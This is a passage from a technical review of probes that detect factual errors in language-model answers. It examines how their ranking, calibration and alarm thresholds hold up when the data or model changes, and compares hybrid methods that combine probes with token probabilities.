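The entity probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, then ran every model's answers through every other model and its probe. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on labelled text from the smaller Llama also scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own text. Reusing labels in this way is useful because they are expensive.

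They infer that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. That fits the results, but it means that a Llama probe evaluating Qwen's text isn't measuring Qwen's uncertainty, which it has no access to. It can only use Llama's representation of the text, including whether Llama recognizes the names. Models trained on similar data will tend to have learned the same facts and to invent details about the same obscure subjects, which could produce this kind of transfer without a universal signal of truth. Probes on larger models were better detectors, as expected if detection depends on what the model has learned, although their adapters also had more weights.

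### The retest on whole answers

Stacey and colleagues later tested one of the released probes, trained on 10,000 answers, in ProbeDrift. Its PRR was 0.01 on XSum, −0.01 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.05 on PubMedQA, all at chance level. They conclude that the larger training set, the entity labels and the adapters did not make the probe more robust than the others.

The retest, however, treated each whole answer as a single entity. If the score of an entity is its highest token score, one suspicious name determines the score of a 54-word summary. The labels were AlignScore's grades for the whole answer, which agreed only weakly with human judgement on XSum. Errors in a summary also often contradict the article, and Obeso and colleagues state that their method doesn't target this type of error. The retest shows that nobody should use the probe unchanged to grade whole answers, but it doesn't test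 whether the probe finds false entities inside them.

The results on short answers suggest that something else in the set-up also lowered the scores. A TriviaQA answer averages about two words, so treating it as one entity is close to what Obeso and colleagues did. They reported an AUROC of 0.97 on TriviaQA, which was part of the training data. A ranking that good would normally have a PRR far above the 0.37 measured on TriviaQA in the retest. The prompts and the grading differed between the two tests, and either could be responsible. A fairer retest would use the original procedure to label the entities in PubMedQA answers and score the probe on those.

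### From short-answer benchmarks to open-ended text

Labelled long answers are expensive, so Srey and colleagues asked how well a probe works on long answers without training on any labelled ones. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from their seven benchmarks, which have short, yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. They then had three models write texts of up to 512 tokens about 500 entities. A hundred of these were people from one set of biographies, and the other 400 came from eight more domains: a second set of biographies, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and movies. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite split the texts into claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled the claims. Each domain had between about 540 and 980 claims per model.

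For comparison, they trained probes on 256 labelled claims from the first set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over the other eight domains, with the benchmark-trained probe before the slash and the biography-trained probe after it:

| Input | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
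| Lookback ratio | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| Top-m probabilities at every layer | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 |
| Internal variance | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Benchmark-trained probes, which were trained without labelled claims, did as well as or better than biography-trained probes when they used top-m probabilities or internal variance. With hidden states or the lookback ratio, they did no better and mostly worse. But the eight domains are new to both kinds of probe, so these results don't show how benchmark-trained probes compare with probes trained on labels from the target domain. On the first set of biographies, where the 256 labels came from the target domain, the best biography-trained probe scored 0.78 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for the best benchmark-trained probe.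 The two were level on Llama.

The benchmark-trained probes did not clearly beat methods that need no training. Averaging the predictions of several of these probes raised the best result to 0.61 on Gemma and 0.66 on Llama, while the best untrained methods reached 0.68 on Qwen, 0.63 on Gemma and 0.66 on Llama. The differences in either direction are about as large as the standard error of 0.01. Entropy alone, one of the three numbers that make up internal variance, does as well as the probe or slightly better on every model without training. The probe may therefore have transferred mainly by keeping the rule that higher entropy means more doubt.

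The averages combine domains with very different scores. On Qwen, the probe with top-m probabilities scored 0.80 for movies but 0.62 for events. The hidden-state probe scored 0.51 for events. On Gemma, all the benchmark-trained probes scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for books. Only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were false, so these figures have standard errors of around 0.05 and can't be distinguished from chance.

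The labeling method also changed between domains. GPT-5.4-Mini had reference texts for the first set of biographies but relied on its own knowledge for the rest. It accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the first set and 67% in the second, although the prompts were nearly the same. The sets covered different people, so some of this gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy, but a probe trained on the first set was also tested against labels made by a different standard. The choice of judge mattered too. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite accepted all 104 book claims in a check, which gives a kappa of 0 against the human labels, so Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.4-Mini.

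All of these AUROCs are well below the 0.86 that Obeso and colleagues report for a linear probe on HealthBench. They trained their probe on thousands of long answers with labelled entities, which is probably an important reason for the gap, since training on short answers lowered their probes' AUROC by about 0.10. The rest of the gap could come from the prompts, the labels or the difference between entities and claims, but no experiment has tested both kinds of probe on the same text.

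Srey and colleagues also ran the claims through a model that hadn't written them. On Gemma's text, the best benchmark-trained probes averaged 0.63 with signals from Qwen3-4B, a model a third of Gemma's size, and 0.61 with Gemma's own. The choice of signal still mattered, since a lookback-ratio probe that used Gemma to check Qwen's text scored 0.44. But as with the entity probes, the successful cases suggest that much of what transfers is how plausible a claim looks to language models in general. Such a probe can help with a commercial model whose internal signals are inaccessible, but it will tend to miss errors that look plausible to both models.

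## Confidence values and alarm thresholds after a shift

Most of the results so far concern ranking, and AUROC and PRR ignore the scale of a probe's scores. But a user who blocks every answer above a certain risk depends on that scale. A probe can do well in every ranking test on a new dataset and still produce risk estimates that are several times too high.

### When only the error rate changes

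Suppose a developer trains a probe on questions that the language model gets wrong 40% of the time, and users then ask easier questions that it gets wrong 10% of the time. Suppose also that only the error rate P(y) changes, while P(h|y), the distribution of hidden states within wrong answers and within right answers, stays the same. As in the calculation for SciQ and TriviaQA, the odds of error for every hidden state are then multiplied by (0.1/0.9) / (0.4/0.6), or one sixth.

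If the probe was well calibrated in training, a stated risk of 0.60 meant odds of 1.5. After the shift, the odds are one sixth of that, or 0.25, which is a probability of 0.20. The probe still outputs 0.60 because its weights haven't changed. A user who wants to block answers with a true risk above 30% would now have to set the threshold at a stated risk of 0.72.

Alarms become less reliable for the same reason. Suppose that at the developer's threshold, the probe catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, this gives:

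| | Training (40% wrong) | Use (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 320 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 180 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 73% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 14% | 3% |

The probe separates wrong answers from right ones exactly as well as before, but more than two thirds of its alarms are now false. If π is the error rate, TPR the share of wrong answers caught and FPR the share of right answers flagged, the general formula is:

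share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how detectors would perform when 1% to 10% of cases are attacks. At an error rate of 1%, only 4% of our probe's alarms would be real.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an example from outside language models, in which one detector was applied to three pools of data named after US economic announcements. In the first pool, all cases were positive and all alarms were real. In the second, 82% of cases were positive and 91% of alarms were real. Treating the average precision of these two pools, 95.5%, as a property of the detector would have led to a large overestimate for the third, where 10.5% of cases were positive and 18.3% of alarms were real. The formula gave 17.7%. This is a fairly easy test of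 the formula, because the calculation used the third pool's own rate of positives and TPR, so only the FPR had to carry over.

### Why the correction can fail

The correction requires the new error rate, π, which a developer can estimate without labels if P(h|y) is unchanged. Our probe flags a share 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) of all answers. If it flags 26% of the new answers, then π = (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 10%.

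If errors also look different in the new hidden states, the probe might catch only 60% of wrong answers and flag 30% of right ones. With the same 10% error rate, it would flag 33% of answers, and 18% of these alarms would be real. The estimate without labels would put the error rate at 22%, and the formula would then give 53% as the share of alarms that are real. Even with the true error rate, the formula would give 31%.

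If P(h|y) is the same on both datasets, a probe's AUROC must be too, apart from sampling noise, so a clear drop proves that P(h|y) has changed. Stacey and colleagues found large losses in ranking for most probes, which suggests that P(h|y) often changes in practice. A stable AUROC doesn't prove that P(h|y) is unchanged, because all the scores could move up or down together without changing their order.

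A cleverer method can't remove the need for labels either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that unlabelled data from the new distribution can't guarantee calibration. Two datasets can look identical without labels, even though answers with the same score are wrong 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any probability a method assigns to those answers will be off by at least 0.25 on one of the datasets.

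Afrin and Shihab also tested corrections on language models acting as judges. Each judge stated a probability that an answer was correct. These scores don't come from probes, but rescaling them raises the same problem. They fitted a rescaling in one of eight domains, which ranged from mathematics to summarisation, and applied it in another. When they simulated a change in the error rate alone, correcting for the true rate improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and correcting for a rate estimated without labels improved it to 0.214. When they reversed the relation between score and correctness, the Brier score stayed at about 0.31 with every method they tried.

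On real changes of domain, the rescaling alone improved the Brier score by 0.052 over the judges' raw probabilities. Adding the estimated error-rate correction made the score 0.023 worse than with the raw probabilities. Afrin and Shihab conclude that real changes of domain involve more than a change in error rate. This is plausible, but noise may explain part of the loss, because each rescaling was based on only 24 labelled answers and each correction on 16 unlabelled scores. The simulations used 200 labelled answers.

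### One probe for six language models

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives the most detailed example of a probe whose ranking degrades less than its threshold after a shift. The probes predict whether a response contains material that its sources don't support. A separate language model, the observer, only reads the source text, the question and the finished response. The method averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response's tokens, keeps the 512 directions with the most variance, and fits a logistic regression. Training used 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, and testing used 2,700 others, of which 34.9% contained unsupported material.

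The probes had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same observers directly whether anything in the response was unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and didn't tune it.

The observer design is meant to work for any generator, the model that wrote the response. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probes with one of RAGTruth's six generators left out. All six had answered the same prompts, so the training data still contained the test prompts with other models' responses. When they also removed those prompts, leaving a generator out changed the AUROC on its responses by −0.003 on average, with a range of −0.018 to +0.013. All six models date from 2023, so newer ones may differ more. Running the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used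 in training lowered the AUROC more, by between 0.02 and 0.16.

Pooling the responses somewhat overstates how well the best probe ranks them. Its AUROC was 0.894 on all the responses together, but averaged 0.859 when computed separately for each of the three tasks and 0.857 for each of the six generators. As with ReDeEP on the same benchmark, error rates differ between the groups, from 17.8% to 64.3% by task and from 9.3% to 55.8% by generator. The drop in AUROC is much smaller than ReDeEP's, so this probe does detect errors within each task. Response length explains little of the probe's skill, since comparing only responses of similar length reduced the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

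Pooling tasks also hides calibration errors. Over all the responses, the ECE was between 0.073 and 0.088, but within a single task it reached 0.121. Errors in opposite directions cancel when tasks share a bin. If a probe assigns an error probability of 0.4 to equally large groups of answers from two tasks, and the true error rates are 0.3 and 0.5, each task has a gap of 0.1 but the pooled gap is zero. With the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the per-task ECEs. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) similarly finds that overall calibration scores for language models can greatly understate the error in some regions of the data.

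The threshold failed most clearly on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 10% of responses contained unsupported material. Rathmayr and colleagues flagged every response with a probability above 0.5 and reported F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of unsupported responses caught. The best probe's F1 was 0.763 on the pooled data but only about 0.40 on each of these two generators. Of GPT-4's 450 test responses, 42 contained unsupported material. For example, the probe would get an F1 of 0.40 if it caught 30 of them and raised 76 false alarms.

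The lower error rate alone accounts for much of this fall. A probe that catches 80% of unsupported responses and flags 16% of supported ones has an F1 of 0.76 when the error rate is 34.9%, but 0.49 when it is 10%. The rest of the fall is consistent with weaker ranking, as the AUROC was 0.811 on GPT-4's responses and 0.824 on GPT-3.5-turbo's. The threshold failed even though the training data included responses from both models.

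The training method probably made this worse. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted the training responses so that supported and unsupported ones counted equally, so the probabilities are based on an error rate of 50%. If P(h|y) were the same for every generator, a stated probability of 0.50 would correspond to a risk of only 9% for GPT-4. They didn't test this correction for the error rate, but they warn that anyone whose error rate differs from RAGTruth's must choose their own threshold.

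Averaging the probe's score with that of a separately trained text classifier reduced the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.037. It also raised F1 on the two low-error generators to 0.56 to 0.58, still far below the combination's pooled F1 of 0.82. On HaluEval, another benchmark, the probes alone had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the 0.5 threshold was even less suitable there, but give no figures for this.

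### Other measurements of calibration under shift

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language-model judge's verdict was right, with the Brier score as the training loss. The training data came from PPE, a collection with one part on human preferences and another on correctness. JudgeBench and RewardBench served as new datasets. The table gives the ECE averaged over six judges, for the probes and for the confidence that the judges stated in words:

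| | PPE correctness | PPE preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The probes' calibration error was roughly twice as high on JudgeBench as on PPE correctness, and roughly three times as high on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the judges were right more often than the cautious probes suggested. This resembles the fall in error rate from 40% to 10%. The judges' stated confidence is usually too high, but this matters little when nearly every verdict is right. The researchers consider the probes' caution desirable where mistakes do serious harm, but users can't rely on it, because the same mechanism would make a probe overconfident on a dataset with more errors than its training data.

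The opposite failure also occurred on JudgeBench, where the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave reasonable probabilities (ECE of 0.08) but a poor ranking (AUROC of 0.58).

Srey and colleagues found much larger calibration errors even without a shift. Of their 19 features, internal variance had the lowest average ECE, at 0.15. Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers had a higher AUROC, but their ECE was 0.23. SATMD's distances had an ECE of 0.62, while a probe that always answers 0.5 can't have an ECE above 0.5. The stopping rule may have contributed to these errors, because training ended when the AUROC on validation data stopped improving, and AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the probabilities. When they moved probes between benchmarks, the features with the best ranking were often not the best calibrated, and some compact features stayed comparatively stable.

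Studies of trained confidence estimates other than probes have found similar results. In *CALIBER* (2026), some competing methods ranked errors slightly better than the proposed method on new datasets but had higher calibration error. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns how token probabilities relate to agreement between answers. The method was well calibrated in distribution, but on different mathematics data it was worse calibrated than the raw token probabilities.

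A fixed threshold can be too permissive on one benchmark and needlessly strict on another. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies probes that save computation by cutting a model's reasoning short, with an error tolerance of 0.1 and no adjustment for the new benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a standard probe saved 64% of the computation, but its error rate was 0.27, well above the tolerance. On MATH-500, the error rate was below 0.01, but the probe saved only 25%.

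### What to report, and how many labels a check needs

A threshold test is realistic only if the researcher fixes the threshold before seeing labels from the new dataset. The study of hijacked agents does this by choosing the threshold that flags 80% of the positive cases in the training data. Choosing the best threshold for each test set would hide the failure users will encounter.

For each new dataset, the researcher should then report the error rate, the calibration error, the share of wrong answers missed and the share of right answers flagged. F1 is a poor substitute for the last two because it changes with the error rate. A rule that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.52 when 35% of answers are wrong and 0.18 when 10% are. From the two shares, readers can work out how useful the alarms would be at their own error rate, as long as P(h|y) is similar.

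About 200 randomly chosen, labelled answers from the new source are enough for a first check. The standard error of an error rate π measured on n answers is √(π(1 − π)/n), which is 2.1 percentage points for π = 0.1 and n = 200. The 95% interval then runs from about 6% to 14%. If P(h|y) is unchanged, a stated risk of 0.60 would correspond to an actual risk between 0.13 and 0.27, a wide range but well below 0.60. Comparing averages also gives a lower bound on the calibration error, because Afrin and Shihab prove that it is at least the difference between the average stated risk and the actual error rate. If the stated risks average 0.25 and 10% of the answers are wrong, the calibration error is at least 0.15.

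The same 200 labels give a much less precise estimate of missed errors than of false alarms, because only about 20 of the answers are wrong. If the probe catches 80% of them, the standard error of that share is 9 points, compared with 3 points for the share of right answers flagged. Reducing the 9 points to 4 takes about 100 wrong answers, or about 1,000 labels. Checking only the alarms takes fewer labels. Fifty labelled alarms are enough to tell whether 73% or 31% are real, but they don't show how many errors the probe misses.

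ECE also needs more than 200 labels. With 200 answers split into ten bins of 20, even a perfectly calibrated probe can have an expected ECE of up to about 0.05, because random gaps in different bins don't cancel out. A formal guarantee needs even more labels. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that declares a rescaling unsafe only when the labels are enough to prove that its calibration error is too large. The test needs at least 1,266 labels per domain to keep the margin for sampling error within 0.05, and with 1,024 it detected only 13% of the harmful cases.

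A few labels can be more useful for adjusting the probabilities than for certifying them. Afrin and Shihab used 16 labelled answers from the new domain for temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every stated probability by one fitted number. This improved the Brier score by 0.171 on average and made 9% of transfers worse. Temperature scaling fitted on the old domain improved the score by nearly as much, 0.147. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log odds, improved it by only 0.052 when fitted on the old domain and made 34% of transfers worse. The constant partly reflects the old domain's error rate, which may be why it transfers badly. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling may therefore come from leaving out the constant rather than from the new labels. The judges in this study were badly overconfident before scaling, and a trained probe may have less to gain.

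Adjusting the probabilities also changes the effect of an existing threshold. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other domains but still accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the expected cost of decisions rose. A developer who rescales a probe should therefore choose a new threshold and test it on labelled answers that were not used for the rescaling or for choosing the threshold.

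## Combining a probe with signals that need no training

Rescaling a probe's probabilities can't fix a bad ranking, but for short answers a developer often has a better ranking available. A middle-layer probe on Llama ranks answers slightly better than maximum sequence probability (MSP), the probability the model gave its own answer, when the probe was trained on the same dataset, and worse when it wasn't. A developer could use the probe for answers that resemble its training data and MSP for the rest, but would need a way to identify those answers without labels.

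### Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, which the density-based probes also use. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, both centred on 0, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The state (1, 0) has a squared distance of 1²/1 = 1, and the state (0, 1) has 1²/0.01 = 100. Both are one unit from the centre, but the second is ten standard deviations away because the training answers hardly vary in that direction.

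SATMD treats a large distance as evidence that an answer is wrong, but a hybrid can instead treat it as a reason to distrust the probe. The hybrid's use depends less on how well distance predicts errors, which it does poorly by itself. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* reports that ranking answers by the distance of their averaged hidden states usually gave a prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) near or below zero, with the exception of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

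The distance detects unfamiliar inputs, but it can't detect a change in how hidden states relate to errors, because it depends only on the hidden state. Suppose a model correctly named the holder of a public office when the probe was trained, and someone else has since taken over. The model still gives the old name from the same hidden state, so the distance is unchanged, but the answer is now wrong.

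The distance can also raise a false alarm. If a new prompt format changes the hidden states only in directions that don't affect the probe's output, a hybrid that switches by distance will stop using a probe that still works.

### Adding token probabilities as features

A simpler hybrid learns how much weight to give each signal during training, without measuring familiarity. Vazhentsev and colleagues added MSP to the inputs of the regression that turns SATRMD's distances into an uncertainty score. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, this version had the best average rank of 14 methods on Llama. It scored 0.816 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.405 for MSP, but the scores were much closer on TriviaQA, at 0.702 and 0.687. It added less than 8% to the model's running time, whereas leading methods that sample several answers added more than 300%.

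Under distribution shift, the learned combination can do much worse than one of its inputs. In ProbeDrift, SATRMD with MSP as a feature scored 0.60 on Llama's short answers without a shift, 0.30 with leave-one-dataset-out training, and between 0.05 and 0.21 in the other conditions. MSP alone would have scored 0.57 in every condition.

Answer length may be part of the reason. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.81 and a 50-token summary has one of 0.005. In training data made up of summaries, the sequence probability is close to 0 for nearly every answer, so the regression has little basis for setting its weight. On short answers it ranges widely between 0 and 1, so a badly chosen weight matters a lot. No experiment has isolated this effect.

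Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tested the same idea with probes that use the hidden state itself. They call the added inputs data-agnostic features, meaning that they don't depend on a dataset's subject matter. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum over tokens of both the negative log probability of the chosen token and the entropy of the next-token distribution.

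The probe was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. It used the 4,096 entries of the last answer token's hidden state at a middle layer, with or without the four or five added features. Ha and Vo used three multiple-choice datasets (MMLU, RACE and SWAG) and three short-answer datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Winogrande). Within each format, they trained on one or two datasets and tested on another, which gives nine transfer tests per model. The table shows the average AUROC over those nine tests:

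| Model and format | Hidden state only | With added features | Tests in which AUROC rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, multiple-choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5 of 9 |
| Mistral-7B, multiple-choice | 0.69 | 0.71 | 9 of 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, short answers | 0.62 | 0.68 | 9 of 9 |
| Mistral-7B, short answers | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9 of 9 |

The largest gains came on TriviaQA, where a Llama probe trained on SQuAD improved from 0.67 to 0.78. But these comparisons don't include the added features by themselves, so they don't show whether the hidden state contributed anything after the shift. If token probabilities alone reached 0.78 on TriviaQA, it would be better to drop the probe.

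Ha and Vo attribute the mixed results to probes that give the added features too little weight. They measured each feature's contribution with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The five added features contributed more than any entry of the hidden state for Mistral on MMLU, but they did not rank above all the hidden-state entries in any configuration for Llama on SWAG. Added features can be underweighted because each split in a decision tree uses whichever feature best separates the training labels. The tree may therefore choose a hidden-state entry that identifies an error-prone topic, even if that entry is useless on another dataset.

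However, this explanation fits only one of the four tests in which AUROC fell, the one where Ha and Vo trained the Llama probe on SWAG and tested it on MMLU. In the other three, they trained on MMLU, RACE or both, where the added features ranked at the top, and tested on SWAG. Llama's option probabilities may be a weak sign of error on SWAG, which would also explain why a probe trained there gives them little weight. All four tests had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.55 with and without the added features, so the declines could also be noise.

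They also tried keeping only the 300 hidden-state entries that correlated most strongly with correctness, so that the added features would compete with fewer inputs. They expected the added features to raise accuracy most with 300 entries, less with one full layer, and least with five layers. This order held in seven of nine tests for three of the four combinations of model and format, but in only three of nine for Llama on multiple-choice questions.

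### Switching by distance

A developer can instead fix the rule for combining the signals in advance. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested one such method, HUQ (hybrid uncertainty quantification), which combines MSP with SATMD or SATRMD. According to Stacey and colleagues, HUQ uses MSP alone for answers near the training data and mixes in the probe for answers farther away. This is the opposite of trusting the probe near its training data, but it makes some sense for density-based probes, which are meant to flag unfamiliar answers. However, the regression in these probes was also fitted to the training data.

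HUQ-SATRMD had the best average rank in the original leave-one-dataset-out test, which used 400 training answers from each of the other datasets. It beat MSP in four of seven comparisons, but by more than 0.02 only on SciQ (0.644 against 0.582) and MMLU (0.770 against 0.405). The MMLU result is odd because the same method scored only 0.609 when trained on MMLU itself. Something other than the distribution shift, such as the grader that supplied the training labels, may have affected it.

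HUQ's rule becomes a problem under larger shifts, because the probe influences nearly every score when nearly every test answer is far from the training data. In the three ProbeDrift conditions beyond leave-one-dataset-out, the two HUQ hybrids scored between −0.14 and 0.25 on Llama's short answers. Five of these six scores were within 0.05 of the density-based probe used alone, so MSP contributed almost nothing in those cases.

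Stacey and colleagues reversed the direction in a method they call Hybrid Back-Off. It combines a middle-layer SAPLMA probe with MSP in four steps:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new answer and of each of the N training answers.
2. Find the new answer's rank r among all N + 1 distances, with the smallest first, and set R = r / (N + 1).
3. Give MSP a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe gets the remainder.
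4. Replace the probe's and MSP's uncertainty scores by their ranks among the test answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and take the weighted average.

Suppose the probe ranks an answer at 0.90, near the doubtful end, and MSP ranks it at 0.40. A distance rank of 360 out of 1,800 training answers gives R = 0.2. The weights are then 0.7 for MSP and 0.3 for the probe, so the combined score is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.55. If R is 0.6 instead, MSP gets all the weight and the score is 0.40.

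Even without a shift, the rule gives the probe an average weight of only 0.125. If the test answers resemble the training answers, R is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of the test answers get MSP's score unchanged. In the other half, the probe's weight averages 0.25.

The table gives PRR on short answers for Llama before the slash and Gemma after it:

| Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
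|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATMD with MSP as a feature | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.24 / −0.18 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| SATRMD with MSP as a feature | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.52 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.59 | −0.14 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.53 | −0.08 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
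| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| MSP | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

Without a shift, Hybrid Back-Off beats both of its components on both models, so even a small contribution from the probe improves MSP's ranking. In the last three columns, Hybrid Back-Off scores exactly the same as MSP. The method keeps the probe from making the ranking worse there, but it doesn't make the probe transfer. A developer who expects only such data could use MSP and skip the training.

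Leave-one-dataset-out is the only shifted condition in which the probe could add something, and the evidence that it does is weak. Hybrid Back-Off beats MSP by 0.04 on Llama but trails it by 0.03 on Gemma. Stacey and colleagues also used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method. On Llama, its lead over MSP is 0.06 on SciQ but averages only 0.02 on TriviaQA and CoQA, which they did not use to make that choice.

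The rejected version sets MSP's weight equal to R, so it relies almost entirely on the probe for the most familiar answers. In the three conditions with larger shifts, it also matched MSP's average of 0.57 on Llama. This suggests that R was close to 1 for nearly all the test answers, which would mean the distance detected those shifts very well.

With leave-one-dataset-out training, however, the rejected version scored 0.51 on TriviaQA and CoQA, below MSP's 0.57. The probe alone scored 0.40. Some answers must have ranked as familiar, and relying on the probe for those lowered the score. Hybrid Back-Off did better, at 0.59, because it never gives the probe more than half the weight.

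### Long answers and single answers

The method depends on having a good signal to fall back on. On long answers, where MSP is at chance, Hybrid Back-Off scores between −0.01 and 0.03 under shift on Llama and between −0.10 and −0.05 on Gemma. The method also discards useful information when there is no shift. The probe alone scores 0.32 on both models when trained on the test dataset, but mixing it with MSP lowers the score to 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma.

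Other untrained methods for scoring whole long answers are too weak to replace MSP, but there are more options for scoring individual claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues combined SATRMD with claim-conditioned probability, an untrained score for single claims derived from the model's token probabilities. On claims from Mistral-7B, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.716 and SATRMD had 0.647. Combining them with HUQ gave 0.750. They did not present this as a test under distribution shift, so it shows only that the two signals complement each other on claims.

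Hybrid Back-Off also needs the whole test set, because it ranks each answer's probe score and MSP against those of the other answers. Stacey and colleagues point out that computing PRR requires such a ranking anyway. But an assistant deciding whether to show an answer has only that answer. A developer could store the scores of a few hundred recent, unlabelled answers and rank each new one against them. Scores from the original training data would work poorly after a large shift, because many new answers could fall beyond the stored range and tie.

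The output is a weighted rank, so it doesn't estimate the risk of error. If every answer is far from the training data, a threshold of 0.8 flags the 20% with the lowest sequence probability, whether 5% or 40% of the answers are wrong. Anyone who needs a risk estimate has to fit one to labelled answers from the new source.

### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

Hybrid Back-Off stops using the probe when the data change too much. Another approach tries to remove the effect of the change from the score. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested it on statistics computed from a model's internal signals without any training. One of them, the hidden score, measures how spread out the token vectors are:

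hidden score = (1/m) log det(H Hᵀ)

Here H has one row for each of the text's m tokens, and a higher score suggests an error. Yeats and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read prepared answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They made wrong answers by changing the number. For the smallest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting. On all three together, its AUROC was only 0.56, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

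Their remedy, perturbation normalisation, compares each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, computed the statistic f for all six copies, and rescaled the original's value:

normalised score = (f(original) − mean of f over the copies) / standard deviation of f over the copies

Suppose a correct multiplication has a hidden score of 5.0, and its copies average 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct date has a score of 8.0, and its copies average 8.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The raw scores differ by 3, but both normalised scores are −2.

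With this change, the hidden score's AUROC on the three subjects together rose from 0.56 to 0.96. That is higher than its original AUROC on any single subject, so the method must do more than put the subjects on a common scale. An example from Yeats and colleagues suggests that it also lets a wrong answer be compared with the right one, as in a multiple-choice question. If the answer to 4 × 3 is given as 11, one of the altered copies gives 12 instead. This is legitimate because nobody has to know which copy is right, but it makes the task easier than judging one answer alone. The reported comparisons don't include the probability the model gives to each of the seven numbers, which would be a useful baseline.

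The experiment covers only one model and numerical answers in a fixed template, and the AUROCs come from whichever layer did best on the test. Applying the method to names would require plausible substitutes, and a summary has no single element to alter. The method also has to process several extra copies of every answer, so it loses part of a probe's computational advantage.

In principle, f could be the output of a trained probe. A probe that had only learned to recognize the task would give the original and its copies the same score. Their difference would be zero, so the shortcut would no longer affect the ranking. Yeats and colleagues normalized only untrained statistics, so they did not test whether normalizing a probe's output would help it on a new dataset.
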